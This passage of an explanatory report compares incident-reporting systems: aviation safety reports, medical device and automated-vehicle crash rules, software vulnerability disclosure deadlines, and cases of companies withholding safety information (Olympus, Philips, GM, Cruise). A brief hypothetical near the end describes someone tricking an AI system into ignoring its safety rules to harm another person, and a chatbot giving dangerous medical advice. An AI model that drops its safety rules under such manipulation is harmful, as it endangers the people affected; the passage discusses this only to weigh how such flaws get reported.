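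The reports can't show how often incidents happen, because nobody knows what share of them people report. Suppose one airline's crews make 100 altitude errors and report 40, while another's make 200 and report 20. The safer airline would appear to have twice as many errors. Reporters also differ in what they gain from filing. A pilot who may have broken a rule gets some protection, but a mechanic who notices a badly designed part may get nothing. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 53% of the reports in February 2026 and mechanics sent 3%, according to figures in NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). NASA also doesn't verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*.

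### Many more reports, but fewer alerts

In its first quarter, the system produced 130 alerts about possible hazards. Billings and colleagues reported that the FAA and others responded to 108 and were acting on 70. One alert in 1979 led an airport to resurface a runway that was dangerously slippery when wet. But according to Eisenbraun, when an advisory committee asked that year whether the system had improved safety, the FAA gave largely negative answers, while aviation groups described significant benefits.

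NASA has published running totals of reports and alerts at several anniversaries. The table shows approximate averages for the periods between those anniversaries, calculated from the 1996 and 2026 newsletters and *ASRS*, a NASA paper from about 2002 posted on an FAA safety website.

| Period | Reports a year | Alerts a year | Alerts per 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 to 1996 | 16,900 | 125 | 7.4 |
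| 1996 to 2002 | 36,700 | 250 | 6.8 |
| 2002 to 2026 | 72,600 | 173 | 2.4 |

After 2002 the number of reports roughly doubled, but the number of alerts fell by about 30%. The system had produced 89 alerts per 1,000 reports in its first quarter of operation, perhaps because pilots were finally reporting hazards that had existed for years. Later reports may have repeated what NASA already knew. NASA may also have become more selective, or lacked the staff to follow up more cases.

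Some of the growth probably came from company programmes too. Airlines can send NASA copies of reports their staff made internally, and by 2002 most airline programmes supported sharing their data. A rise in NASA's intake therefore doesn't always mean more people chose to bypass their employer.

The number of alerts also understates the system's contribution, because researchers can use the reports to study problems that no single incident reveals. NASA credits the reports with considerable influence on the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity during critical phases of flight. Even so, the fall in alerts is a good reason not to judge a reporting system by how many reports it receives.

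### Hospitals that report medical devices

In 1990, Congress required American hospitals to report injuries involving medical devices, with the manufacturer as the first outside recipient of most injury reports. In the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997, Congress directed the FDA to plan a system that would limit this requirement to a representative sample of hospitals. The FDA set up the MedSun network of clinical facilities, but the general requirement remains in force.

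The hospital duty has had little visible effect on the FDA's totals, since manufacturers still send nearly all the reports in MAUDE. Changes to the paperwork may have had a larger effect. Mishali and colleagues found that voluntary reports rose sharply in 2015, when the FDA updated its electronic filing system. Manufacturers' reports increased after 2018, when the FDA began letting them summarise malfunctions, and reached 3,135,501 events in 2022. These are correlations, and an easier form can produce more reports without revealing a new kind of hazard.

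Since December 2019, Canadian hospitals have had to report serious device incidents directly to the regulator, Health Canada, within 30 days of documenting them. Health Canada (2019) justified the rule by noting that such incidents were "significantly under-reported". Under this rule, if staff had documented the pump injury on 2 March, the regulator would have had the hospital's own account by 1 April, two weeks before the maker's deadline for reporting to the FDA. But the 30-day period doesn't start if a hospital never documents the incident. MedTech Dive notes that private clinics and long-term care homes are exempt.

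Health Canada received more than 11,000 device reports in 2017 and 39,304 in 2020, the first full year in which hospitals had to report, according to its *Drug and medical device highlights 2020*. Hospitals sent only about 3,500 of the 2020 reports, according to FDAnews' *Canada Increases Surveillance Under Medical Device Action Plan*. Even if none of those would have arrived without the new law, they could account for only about an eighth of the increase. The two totals may not be strictly comparable, since the 2020 figure includes reports from abroad.

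Several other things changed over the same period. Health Canada's *Adverse reactions, medical device incidents and health product recalls in Canada* attributes the long-term growth in reports to the new duty, more products on the market, voluntary reporting by consumers and the expansion of a network of hospitals that already reported incidents. Makers were also newly required to notify the regulator of serious risks within 72 hours. The first full year under the new rules was 2020, when the pandemic changed which devices hospitals used and how heavily they used them.

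Health Canada took two actions (such as issuing safety information) on medical devices in 2020. That number can't show how useful the hospital reports were, because a single report might have prompted an action and thousands of others might have added nothing. The agency said the reporting requirements had been essential during the pandemic, but it was assessing its own policy.

Since 21 March 2026, after a year of voluntary reporting, Australia has required public, private and day hospitals to report medical device incidents to the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), the national regulator. The first stage covers deaths and serious deterioration associated with high-risk devices (Williams, McKie and Cass, 2026, *New mandatory medical device reporting*). General practices and residential aged care homes are exempt.

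Companies that supply devices in Australia must also keep reporting, according to the TGA's *Obligations to report an adverse event for medical devices*. Hospitals and suppliers therefore report in parallel, which could allow the TGA to compare their accounts of an injury. The TGA's progress update gives no figures for hospital reports, and it is too early to judge whether the hospitals' duty to report has helped the agency find hazards.

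### Crash reports on automated vehicles

In June 2021 NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, ordered named companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance. Automated driving systems do all the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance controls steering and speed while a human driver stays attentive. Until then, NHTSA had received few timely crash notices, and manufacturers had been inconsistent about sending them, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

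Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the manufacturer or operator still hears of a crash first, but it has much less discretion over reporting than a device maker. It must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand and the crash involved, for example, a death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an air bag going off, or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. The company doesn't have to decide whether its technology caused the crash, and it must report even unverified allegations. A news story or a lawsuit is enough to start the reporting period. Penalties can reach $27,874 a day for each violation.

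The pump maker, by contrast, could rely on a medical judgement that its device hadn't contributed. A rule based on observable facts is also easier to check, because NHTSA can compare the company's filings with police records or news coverage. Such a rule doesn't guarantee a complete account. In 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise filed a crash report that didn't mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

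The 2025 amendment, in force since 16 June that year, relaxed the order. It extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five (Mayer Brown, 2025). China's and the EU's rules on software vulnerabilities set shorter deadlines. For automated driving systems, companies now report less severe crashes monthly, and generally only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. NHTSA also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash unless they have materially different information. This reduces duplicates, but each company must judge whether its information differs enough to report.

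PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* (2026) reports that, under the revised order, NHTSA expects about 9,574 reports a year from around 110 companies, and expects the time spent on them to fall from 31,319 hours to 19,208. A fall in the number of reports would not show that the vehicles have become safer, because the amendment made fewer crashes reportable.

The counts are also a poor guide to which company's vehicles are safest. NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how far their vehicles have travelled, and a manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically will learn of more crashes than one that waits for owners to complain. A company has to report a crash only once it has notice of it, which creates an incentive to collect less data. After the first report, the company must send any new information it receives, but it doesn't have to look for more.

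The order has given NHTSA earlier notice of individual crashes and more detail about them than the quarterly counts did, which should help it choose what to investigate. To show that the order has helped it find more defects, the agency would have to trace investigations back to the reports that prompted them.

### Separating the rule from everything else

New reporting rules tend to follow a disaster or scandal, which makes people more alert to the problem, and they often come with new forms, penalties and training. People may also be using the product more. Suppose a product causes 1,000 incidents a year and the regulator hears about 10% of them, or 100. After a new rule, use and incidents grow by half and the share reported doubles, so the regulator hears about 20% of 1,500 incidents, or 300. Reports have tripled, but the reporting rate has only doubled, and publicity may have caused part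 of that doubling.

Australia's staged approach provides a comparison group that can remove some of these influences, because the reporting duty covers high-risk devices first. Suppose reports on high-risk devices rise by 60% in the first year, while hospitals' voluntary reports on other devices rise by 25%. If publicity and better training affected both groups equally, the duty would have increased reporting by about 28% (1.60 ÷ 1.25). The true effect could be larger, because a hospital that sets up a reporting office for high-risk devices will probably report more problems with other devices too.

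Canada's exempt clinics could also serve as a comparison group, although they treat different patients and use different equipment. The study of Italian banks that found more reports after inspections used a similar comparison, so its evidence is more convincing than a rise in national totals alone.

Even in a well-controlled comparison, an increase in reports wouldn't prove that the regulator had found more hazards. To measure whether it had, the regulator could record which report first alerted it to the problem behind each recall or safety notice, and whether the maker had already reported that problem. If hospitals' direct reports often came first, the regulator would be learning about hazards that it would otherwise have learned about later or not at all.

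## Software vulnerabilities: telling the vendor first or the government first

Canada and Australia changed their rules so that the regulator would hear about device injuries from hospitals as well as manufacturers. By contrast, security researchers who find a vulnerability, a software flaw that an attacker could exploit, usually tell the company that makes the software and keep the details from the public for weeks or months. This practice, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, provides the strongest argument for telling the maker first. Unlike the medical device route, though, it often involves an outsider who knows about the problem and will publish it if the maker does nothing.

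### From discovery to publication

In an invented case, a researcher finds a flaw in a home router on 1 June 2026 that would let anyone who knew about it take control of the router over the internet. The researcher, known as the finder, sends the vendor a technical description, often with code that demonstrates the flaw. The vendor confirms that the flaw is real, works out how serious it is, and writes and tests a fix. Until the fix is ready, both keep the details secret under an embargo. The vendor then releases the fix, and one or both of them publish an advisory explaining the flaw and how to remove it. Users remain exposed to the flaw until they install the update.

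If the vendor doesn't answer, or if several vendors use the same faulty code, the finder can bring in a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, one of the oldest. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes how the center works with the vendor on patches and helps warn "downstream" vendors, whose products contain the faulty code. CERT/CC usually shows the vendor and the finder a draft of its notice one or two weeks before publication. If the vendor never replies, CERT/CC tries to alert the downstream vendors, sends the original vendor a reminder and then publishes.

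The vendor hears first mainly because it is usually the only one who can fix the flaw. A regulator that received the router report on 1 June could do little except pass it on. Publishing the details that day would also help attackers, who could use them against every router of that model. Medical device reports seldom raise this problem, since knowing that one pump stopped doesn't help anyone disable another.

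But an embargo protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including that of Google's competitors, has evidence that attackers regularly find or acquire the same flaws that researchers are reporting (Google Project Zero, 2019). If the router's vendor takes six months to release a fix, its customers may be under attack for that long without knowing why.

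### Deadlines of 45 and 90 days

For over a decade before joining Project Zero, its researchers let vendors choose when to publish vulnerabilities. Vendors took more than six months to fix many flaws and never fixed some. With a disclosure deadline, the vendor still learns of a flaw first but no longer controls when everyone else finds out.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets the deadline for public disclosure at 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. Project Zero allows 90 days, and if the vendor releases a fix in time, Project Zero waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix.

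| | CERT/CC | Google Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Router flaw, no fix | Details public on 16 July | Details public on 30 August |
| Router flaw, fixed on 1 July | 16 July, unless the parties agree another date | 31 July |
| Attackers already exploiting the flaw | Probably sooner, case by case | Seven-day deadline |
| Extensions | Negotiable, for example if a technical standard has to change | 14 days, if the vendor commits to a fix in that time |
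| Who else gets the details early | Trusted vendors, experts, sponsors and critical infrastructure sites | By default, nobody |

CERT/CC thinks a 45-day deadline is already hard for a large organisation to meet and doesn't think a shorter one would help. It is also more willing to negotiate than Project Zero, which had made exceptions in only 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest was 216 days, for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown. This strictness has an advantage, because a vendor that expects an extension has less reason to hurry.

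The two organisations also disagree about who else should know during the embargo. CERT/CC shares information with people who can contribute to a solution and with sites it believes are at risk. Project Zero generally refuses requests for early access, because it has seen early sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of VulnCheck, a commercial firm, gives the vendor 120 days but lets the firm share the details with its own customers while the vendor works on a patch.

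Publishing a flaw when the deadline passes without a fix could put users at risk. Project Zero argues that publication makes little difference to attackers, because most of its reports cover only one of the several flaws an attack would need, and anyone skilled enough to complete the attack could probably have found another way in. This argument is plausible for a modern phone but less so for the invented router, where a single flaw is enough. Project Zero itself notes that some attackers wait for published flaws that need little extra work.

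### Announcing that a report exists

Since July 2025, Project Zero has also been telling the public about each report within about a week of sending it. Willis (2025) announced this as a trial in which each notice would name the vendor and product and give the report date and deadline, but no technical details. In the router case, the public would learn around 8 June that the vendor had received a report, and would get the details up to 12 weeks later.

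Project Zero's main reason was that many products contain parts from several companies. A chip maker may fix a flaw in its software and send the fix to phone makers, who then take months to include it in their updates. Willis calls this delay the "upstream patch gap". A phone maker that knows about the report can ask the chip maker for the fix.

The notice also makes a vendor's silence easier to interpret, because everyone knows that the vendor has received a report and when. For most serious injuries, the FDA has to rely on the device maker to say when it received a report.

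Willis doesn't expect the notices to help attackers, because all complex software has flaws and a product name reveals little. This seems right for the entries on Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page, which in November 2026 included flaws reported to Apple in "macOS Frameworks" and "Image Frameworks". Naming a simple router would narrow an attacker's search much more. Willis also accepts that the notices may bring unwelcome attention to vendors with no downstream companies to warn, but these vendors receive only a minority of Project Zero's reports.

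### Whether disclosure speeds up patching

Project Zero had counted 2,131 flaws by July 2025 and reports that vendors fixed 95.5% of them before it made them public. That figure includes fixes released during the 14-day extension that Project Zero introduced in February 2015. Of the 1,927 flaws since then, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and 238 during the extension, and missed both deadlines for the other 60.

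The share of flaws that Project Zero published without a fix fell from about 17% before it offered a two-week extension to 3% afterwards. But if the 238 fixes that came after 90 days count as missed deadlines, the later figure is 15.5%, so vendors met the 90-day limit only slightly more often than before. Some vendors may have used the extra two weeks simply because the time was available.

These figures show that vendors can meet a 90-day deadline, but not that the deadline made them faster. Project Zero mentions one vendor whose response time improved by 40% over seven years, and another that doubled how often it released security updates. It chose these examples itself and doesn't compare them with vendors that faced no deadlines.

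*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) tested the effect of disclosure more directly, combining records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published vulnerabilities. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, an increase that would raise a 10% chance of releasing a patch in a given week to about 24%. Instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

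However, finders didn't choose at random which flaws to publish immediately. They may have been quicker to publish flaws that were easy to fix, which would exaggerate the effect, or flaws from vendors with a record of ignoring reports, which would understate it. The data are also at least 20 years old, and vendors now deliver many updates automatically.

A faster patch doesn't always make users safer. Suppose a vendor would take 60 days to fix a secret flaw and 31 days to fix a published one. Publishing immediately gets users the fix 29 days sooner, but gives every attacker the details for 31 days before the fix arrives. This may be worthwhile if many attackers already knew about the flaw, and is harmful if none did. A deadline threatens publication instead of starting with it, which is meant to get most of the speed with less exposure. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*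 models the protected period, the time a vendor has before publication, as a way to influence how fast and how well the vendor patches. But Arora and colleagues measured the effect of publication itself, and the threat of it may have a different effect.

They also found that vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC hadn't handled. They suggested this was because CERT/CC communicated better with vendors and its analysis helped them. Another possible reason is that CERT/CC chooses cases partly by severity, and vendors fix severe flaws faster anyway.

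Deadlines may also speed up some fixes by delaying others. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have put its reports ahead of those without a deadline. That advantage would disappear if every finder set a deadline.

### China's 48-hour rule

Under coordinated disclosure, a government might not learn of a flaw before the public does. China changed this in 2021. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), an Atlantic Council report, covers the new rules and the databases behind them. Companies doing business in China must report software flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with both the product's owner and the ministry. They also may not release code showing how to exploit it.

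When a researcher tells a vendor about a flaw, the government therefore hears about it two days later. The vendor still sends the report, but the researcher can no longer threaten to publish the flaw if the vendor does nothing. The duty also seems to cover flaws that a company finds in other people's software. In December 2021, Chinese regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because it hadn't reported a flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source program that Alibaba didn't make.

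An early report can help a government protect hospitals, power stations and its own networks while the vendor works on a fix. The main concern is that the same government may want to use the flaw. The ministry must share reports with the police ministry and with China's national response centre, which runs its own database. Cary and Del Rosso found that the organisations with access to that database included a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and a military contractor linked to the hacking of an American health insurer. In an interview with The World (2024), Cary compared this to requiring American companies to report flaws to the US cybersecurity agency, with the CIA and the National Security Agency as partners in its database.

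There is good evidence that intelligence agencies can see the reports, but less evidence that they have used flaws obtained under the 48-hour rule. Microsoft observed in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws, and thought the rule was a "likely" cause. Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, wrote in *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government.

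Other evidence concerns different channels. Insurance Journal (2025) describes leaked chats in which employees of i-Soon, a Chinese security firm, discussed asking the police ministry for flaws that contestants had found at a hacking competition. Cary and Del Rosso also studied a separate database run by China's intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security. The database receives at least 1,955 flaws a year from 151 partner companies. They judge that the ministry "almost certainly" evaluates these for offensive use. Since the ministry already had this source, it is hard to know how much the 48-hour rule added.

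The public seems to have learned less after the rule took effect. The response centre published fewer flaws in its database, and by 2022 it had stopped publishing flaws in industrial control systems. Cary and Del Rosso think it was probably waiting for patches. Requiring earlier reports to the government can therefore delay publication.

### The EU's 24-hour rule

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also requires early reports to authorities, but about far fewer flaws. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU have had to report a flaw only if they have reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited it, so they don't have to report one that a researcher has found but nobody has exploited. They must also report severe security incidents affecting their products. Keeping an exploited flaw secret is less useful than secrecy was in the router case, because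 at least one attacker already knows about the flaw.

Suppose the router's vendor learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 14 September that criminals are using another flaw to break into its customers' home networks. It must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notice, with an initial assessment, by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If it releases a fix on 5 October, its final report is due by 19 October. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* page tells manufacturers not to delay the early warning for a deep technical analysis. The EU rule therefore has vendors report an attack first and explain it later, whereas a device maker can usually take 30 days over its first report.

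The manufacturer files once, through an online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes at the same time to ENISA and to a national response team, normally the one in the country where the manufacturer makes its security decisions. That team then forwards the report to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is available. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet*, national teams also share some of the information with the authorities that enforce product rules.

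One objection to the platform is that it collects details of unfixed flaws in one place. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) warns that a leak would turn it into a "shopping list for attackers". Forwarding reports to national teams adds to the risk. If each of 27 teams had an independent 1% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 24%. Even if one group is already exploiting a flaw, a leak could bring in many more attackers.

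The law therefore lets the first national team delay forwarding a report. cyberresilienceact.eu lists three grounds: the nature of the information, doubts about whether a recipient can keep it secure, and a compromised or unavailable platform. It describes this as a power of the authorities, not the manufacturers, but ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a manufacturer can request a delay. The manufacturer can also mark exceptional circumstances in its 72-hour notice, in which case ENISA gets only partial information until the national team releases the rest. The manufacturer can thus influence how soon ENISA sees the full report, though it can't use these options to keep the report from the national team.

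The manufacturer also still decides whether the evidence of an attack is reliable, records when it became aware, and writes and sends the report. A company that doesn't monitor for attacks may never become aware of one, much as a car maker that collects little crash data has fewer crashes to report. The Act mainly changes the sequence, by bringing in the authorities within a day. A national team that hears about an attack from a victim or researcher could check whether the manufacturer had reported it, but the platform isn't yet set up to receive reports from victims and researchers.

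### The European platform's first weeks

The platform opened on time, but manufacturers had little time to prepare. ENISA published the web address and user manual on 10 September, the day before the reporting duty began, according to cyberresilienceact.eu. Markovic (2026) notes in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that manufacturers had to type each report into a web form because their own systems couldn't submit reports automatically. Choosing the wrong national team could invalidate a report, forcing the manufacturer to send it again.

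In mid-October, the platform was also showing the 72-hour notice as due 48 hours after the manufacturer filed its early warning, instead of 72 hours after the manufacturer learned of the attack. A company that sent its early warning two hours after learning of an attack would therefore see the next notice marked overdue 22 hours too soon. The error affected only reminders, not the legal deadline, and ENISA said it would fix it. ENISA upgraded the platform on 4 November, according to its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page.

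The missing voluntary channel matters more for what the authorities learn. The Act allows anyone to report vulnerabilities, incidents and near misses, but ENISA has postponed this part of the platform without giving a date. For now, ENISA tells everyone except manufacturers to contact a national team directly, and warns that the platform may mark their submissions as invalid.

A single flaw may also produce many reports. If attackers exploit a component used in ten companies' products, NCSC Ireland's guidance requires each company to report once it confirms that its own product is affected. This would help the authorities see which products are at risk. ENISA must publish a report on trends every two years. The first is due by September 2028, so outsiders may have to wait until then for evidence on how well the system works.

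### More flaws than vendors can fix

Both designs assume that a vendor can fix a flaw reasonably soon after learning of it. AI is now finding flaws fast enough to make that assumption less reliable. According to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, the number recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

Anthropic, an AI developer, keeps a public ledger of flaws found by AI. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) covered a critical review of the ledger by VulnCheck. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, so only about 4% had a recorded fix. Some may have been reported too recently to expect one. The ledger contained more than twice as many flaws as the 2,131 Project Zero counted over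 about 11 years.

Deadlines make vendors hurry, so they do little for a maintainer who is already working at full capacity. Suppose a volunteer can fix five flaws a month and receives reports of 20. Once the first 90-day deadlines pass, about 15 unfixed flaws will become public every month. A longer deadline would postpone this but wouldn't reduce the number. The volunteer needs help with the fixes, and a finder that uses AI to produce the reports could also use it to draft patches.

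Large vendors may cope better. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. But AI makes long embargoes riskier for everyone, because if one AI system can find a flaw, an attacker's can probably find it too.

The surge also strengthens the case for the EU's narrow reporting threshold over China's broad one. Clubic reports that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. At that rate, a duty to report only exploited flaws would cover about 1,400 of the 100,000. A duty to report every flaw would give officials far more reports than they could study and a much larger store of flaws to protect.

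### When there is no patch and someone is already hurt

The reasons for telling the vendor first are weaker once a product has injured someone. If the hospital in the pump case had sent the FDA a confidential report on the day of the injury, the report wouldn't have helped anyone harm another patient or stopped the maker from investigating. The maker still needs to hear about the injury quickly, because it may be able to prevent the next one, but that is a reason to tell both at once.

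An embargo also needs an end, which in software is normally the release of a fix. Some incidents have no complete fix. For example, a developer can make its chatbot less likely to give dangerous medical advice but can't rule it out. If the regulator had to wait until the developer had solved the problem, the regulator might never hear about the incident. The victim can't wait either, since they may need to know the cause to get the right treatment or claim compensation, and the developer may hold the only records of what happened.

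Deadlines carry over to incident reporting better than secrecy does, as long as someone other than the maker can start the countdown. A hospital or a victim could send the regulator a notice like Project Zero's, naming the product, the type of harm and the date they told the maker. The regulator would learn little about the cause, but it would know that a report was due and could ask for it if it didn't arrive.

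Victims are less able than security researchers to put pressure on a company, though. A researcher can usually demonstrate the flaw and gains professionally from publishing it. A victim may not realise that a product was involved, may be unable to reproduce what happened, and may agree to keep quiet as part of a settlement. A regulator would therefore have to enforce the deadline itself, instead of relying on the threat of publication.

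Some incidents involve both a victim and a method that others could copy. If someone tricks an AI system into ignoring its safety rules and uses the result to harm another person, publishing the trick could lead to more victims. The developer needs the full details immediately, and proposals for reporting flaws in AI models borrow from coordinated disclosure for this reason. On the same day, the regulator can learn that someone was hurt, which system was involved and when the developer found out, without needing a working copy of the trick.

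## Inquiries into failures: what the company knew and what the regulator was told

A regulator normally sees only what a company sends it. After a serious failure, prosecutors, inspectors, legislators and journalists sometimes obtain the company's own files and can compare them with the regulator's. They may then find the step at which a warning stopped, and occasionally the person who stopped it.

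### Olympus and the missing update

Olympus makes duodenoscopes, reusable tubes that doctors pass down a patient's throat to examine the small intestine. In early 2012, about 22 patients at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands caught infections linked to one model. Olympus reported the infections to the FDA.

That summer, the company obtained a report from an independent expert at Delft University of Technology, who had found cracks and crevices in the scope's tip that could harbour bacteria and were very hard to clean. The expert recommended an immediate investigation of all such scopes. Olympus never sent the FDA the supplementary report that this information required. Its top regulatory official, Hisao Yabe, later admitted that he knew the report was required and was involved in the failure to file it, according to *Olympus Medical Systems Corporation, Former Senior Executive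 Admit Distributing Endoscopes*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey.

Two outbreaks in France followed. Olympus filed nothing about five infected patients at Kremlin-Bicêtre in July 2012. It did report three infected patients at the Clinique de Bercy that November, but again did not file a required update.

The worst omission was the Delft findings, which suggested why infections might recur wherever hospitals used the scope. A report of one outbreak, by contrast, could easily point to poor cleaning at one hospital. An auditor who counted first reports would have missed this omission and found two out of three, a respectable rate for this industry.

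Olympus pleaded guilty in December 2018 and paid $85 million. It had made about $33 million in gross profit on the scopes it shipped in the United States from August 2012 to October 2014, while the reports were missing. If a company cared only about those two sums and expected full reporting to end its sales, it would expect to gain by staying silent if it put the chance of detection below about 39%. Yabe received a year's probation and a $5,000 fine, according to Medtech Insight's *Adverse-Event Reporting Failure Leads To Guilty Plea For Olympus, Exec*.

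### Philips and the crumbling foam

Philips Respironics, an American subsidiary of the Dutch company Philips, put sound-absorbing foam in its ventilators and CPAP machines, which blow air through a mask to keep a sleeper's airway open. The foam could break down in heat and humidity, and users could inhale the pieces. The account below draws on inspectors' notes that the FDA (2021) gave the company and on an investigation by ProPublica and the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette*.

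| Date | Inside Philips | What the FDA heard |
|---|---|---|
| June 2010 | Staff find foam particles in a machine a customer returned | Nothing about this machine for about ten years |
| November 2015 | The subsidiary learns that another Philips company is replacing ventilator foam in Japan | No warning |
| June 2018 | New maintenance instructions tell technicians to replace the foam in two ventilator models | Nothing about the change until after the 2021 inspection |
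| Late 2020 | Staff begin two evaluations that rate the risk "unacceptable" | No warning until April 2021 |
| June 2021 | Philips announces a recall | Thousands of older complaints follow |

The two news organisations counted more than 3,700 complaints that Philips had withheld over 11 years. Philips's own analysis in April 2021 confirmed 1,254 complaints about degraded foam since 2014. The FDA has said it received only 30 reports specifically describing foam degradation between 2011 and April 2021, according to a second ProPublica investigation. That is about one report for every 42 complaints Philips confirmed, although the periods differ and some complaints reached the FDA described as "contamination".

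FDA inspectors also searched the company's complaints since 2008 for eight words, including "foam", "black" and "airway", and got more than 222,000 results. Philips objected that this was a very broad search, according to Medtech Insight's *‘A Very Broad Search’* (2021). The objection is fair, because many complaints about a breathing machine will mention an airway but have nothing to do with foam. The inspectors also gave inconsistent end dates for the total, 2021 in one place and 2017 in another. The count of 1,254 is a better guide, but it is probably too low, since it omitted seven of the 17 complaints that Philips had examined in 2018.

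The reporting route failed most clearly with that 2018 examination. Philips staff looked into foam in the ventilators and judged harm unlikely. They reasoned that patients' airways would clear the particles, but this assumed healthy lungs, and the patients needed a machine to breathe. They also relied on a filter that users didn't have to fit. The FDA had most of the raw evidence, including reports on at least 14 of the 17 complaints, but it didn't know that Philips had concluded the foam was breaking down or that technicians were replacing it. Philips reported the maintenance change after the inspection, according to MedTech Dive.

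Philips says it assessed complaints case by case, became aware of the problem's potential significance in early 2021, and later handed over the old complaints "out of an abundance of caution". But the FDA told ProPublica that the company held numerous complaints it should have submitted.

The machines may have done less harm than people first feared. After further testing, Philips (2026) reports that it doesn't expect its sleep therapy machines to cause appreciable harm, and cites 13 studies that found no link between such devices and cancer in people with sleep apnea. Tests on the ventilators continue. Experts consulted by ProPublica disputed the company's earlier reassurances because the foam had tested positive for genetic damage to cells.

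The test results are relevant to the reporting dispute because the duty to report a malfunction depends on how dangerous a recurrence would be. But Philips didn't have those results when it decided not to report. In late 2020 it had evaluations by its own staff that found a risk of life-threatening injury.

The recall affected 15 million devices, according to the FDA. Under a 2024 court-approved agreement, Philips Respironics can't resume selling new sleep and breathing machines in the United States until it meets conditions that include an outside expert's inspection of how it handles device reports.

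### GM's answers about fatal crashes

The ignition switch in some General Motors (GM) cars could slip out of the "run" position on the road, which shut down the engine and could keep the air bags from inflating. According to Consumer Reports (2014), GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, eventually recalled 2.6 million, and officially counted 13 deaths. A compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

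GM had known about the stalling since at least 2004. Anton Valukas, a lawyer who investigated the failure for GM, told a U.S. Senate hearing in July 2014 that an engineer had treated stalling as a matter of customer convenience, not safety, so the committees considering a fix weighed it against its cost. In September 2005 they rejected a new switch because it was too expensive and wouldn't save enough on warranty repairs. An exhibit list from the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) lists an engineering file that GM closed because no solution offered an acceptable business case.

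The committee members told Valukas they hadn't known that the air bags wouldn't inflate after the switch slipped. They had an interest in saying so, but it may be true, because a different group dealt with air bags. If so, GM could have forwarded both groups' findings without telling the regulator that the switch problem caused the air bag problem.

After a fatal crash, NHTSA, the road safety regulator, could send the carmaker a "death inquiry" asking what had happened. Bend Bulletin's *Documents show GM as evasive* (2014), a reprint of a *New York Times* story, describes GM's replies. In 2004 a Saturn Ion swerved into a tree in Texas, killing a passenger, Gene Erickson. A GM engineer concluded that the car had most likely lost power, disabling its air bags. A month later, GM told NHTSA that it hadn't assessed the cause and that there might not be "sufficient reliable information" to do so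 accurately. In some other cases it wrote, "GM opts not to respond."

The withheld finding also mattered to Candice Anderson, who was driving the Ion. She had a trace of an anti-anxiety drug in her blood and pleaded guilty to criminally negligent homicide. She learned only years later that the car was to blame.

NHTSA was in a better position than the FDA was with Olympus, because it knew about these deaths and asked the right question. The answer it got was evasive, but that is easier to interpret than silence, and Milgrom's buyer would have assumed the worst. However, GM was facing a lawsuit from Erickson's family, and its lawyers might have advised saying nothing even if the car had been sound. At the Senate hearing, GM's general counsel couldn't say whether anyone in the legal department had approved the replies.

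Senator Claire McCaskill also said at the hearing that the Valukas report contained a lot of information about GM avoiding the word "stall" in service bulletins for fear of attracting NHTSA's attention. NHTSA staff had accused other manufacturers of similarly avoiding the word "fire", but the evidence about GM came from an internal company investigation.

By 15 May 2009, GM engineers had seen data from cars' black boxes confirming the defect, according to Deadline Detroit. GM did not recall the cars until almost five years later. In 2015, it agreed to pay $900 million to settle criminal charges that included concealing the defect from NHTSA.

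### Cruise's report of a crash without the dragging

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a GM subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

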